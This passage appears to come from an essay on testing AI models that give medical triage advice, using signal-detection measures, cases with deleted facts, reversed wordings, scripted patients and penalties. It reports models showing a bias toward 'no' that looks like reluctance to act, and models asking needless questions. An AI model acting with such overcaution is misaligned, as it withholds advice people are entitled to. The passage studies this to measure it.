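| Onset given: within seconds | Emergency | Emergency care |
| Onset given: over a day | Harmless | Self-care, without needless questions |
| Onset deleted | Emergency in half, harmless in half | A question or a conditional answer |
| Onset given, irrelevant detail deleted | Emergency in half, harmless in half | Same as for the complete case |

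Deleting the onset makes the two versions identical, so the model can't tell them apart in its first reply. Its *H* and *F* should be equal, apart from chance, and its *d*′ should be 0. If the tester makes the model choose between reassuring and referring, *c* measures only its lean. A model that refers the person in 30% of these cases has a *c* of 0.52, and one that refers them in 70% has a *c* of −0.52. This also avoids the labelling problem in the ChatGPT Health comparison, because neither choice counts as correct until the missing fact is known.

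The versions with an irrelevant detail deleted show whether shortening a message is enough to change the advice. The test also needs cases where the message already contains enough to determine the right advice, such as a report of one-sided weakness, so that deleting other facts should make no difference. The same method works in software security. The incomplete case is a function shown without its caller, which in one version checks the length of the input and in the other doesn't.

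Every case should be run in free text and with fixed choices, because the answer format can change both the number and the direction of errors. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) met this problem with human experts. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, they had physicians answer in their own words because early trials had shown that fixed options suggested answers to them.

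Fixed questions also need a reversed version, since some models are biased toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise and, separately, whether it was a mistake. In four of them, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward "no". A triage test could ask both "Does this person need emergency care?" and "Is it safe for this person to wait at home?" If *c* is 0.5 with the first wording and 0.1 with the second, the model's lean toward reassurance is about 0.3, and its bias toward "no" accounts for the other 0.2 in the first result.

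A scripted patient should answer the model's questions. CARE-BENCH's staged cases reveal more over time, but the patient's next message doesn't depend on what the model asked. A scripted patient would mention when the symptoms began only if the model asked, and would say "I don't know" to a question about blood chemistry. The tester would score both the model's first reply and its final advice, because many real users leave after one exchange. A model whose first reply asks an excellent question but gives no safety advice would score badly on that reply and well on its final advice.

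Results should give missed problems and false alarms separately, with the number of cases behind each rate, before any combined score. They should also show how large the errors were in each direction. Readers can then decide how much each kind of error matters and apply their own estimate of how common emergencies are. With 100 different cases of each kind, *c* has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to tell model A from model B in the invented example, but not to tell whether model B's shift of 0.14 was real. Repeating four cases 16 times doesn't give the same precision.

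Clinicians should grade a sample of the free-text replies, and any model judge should come from a different developer than the model it grades. The grading rules need to state in advance how to score a reply such as "be seen today, or go to hospital now if your glucose is high".

The complete and determinable cases make it possible to penalise needless questions. If a missed illness adds 100 points to a model's penalty total and a needless question adds 0.5, a model that asks three needless questions in each of 100 complete cases adds 150 points, more than it would for one missed illness. Some people would consider that too harsh and others too mild, so the results should cover several penalties for needless questions. A model that comes out ahead only when that penalty is zero asks too many of them.
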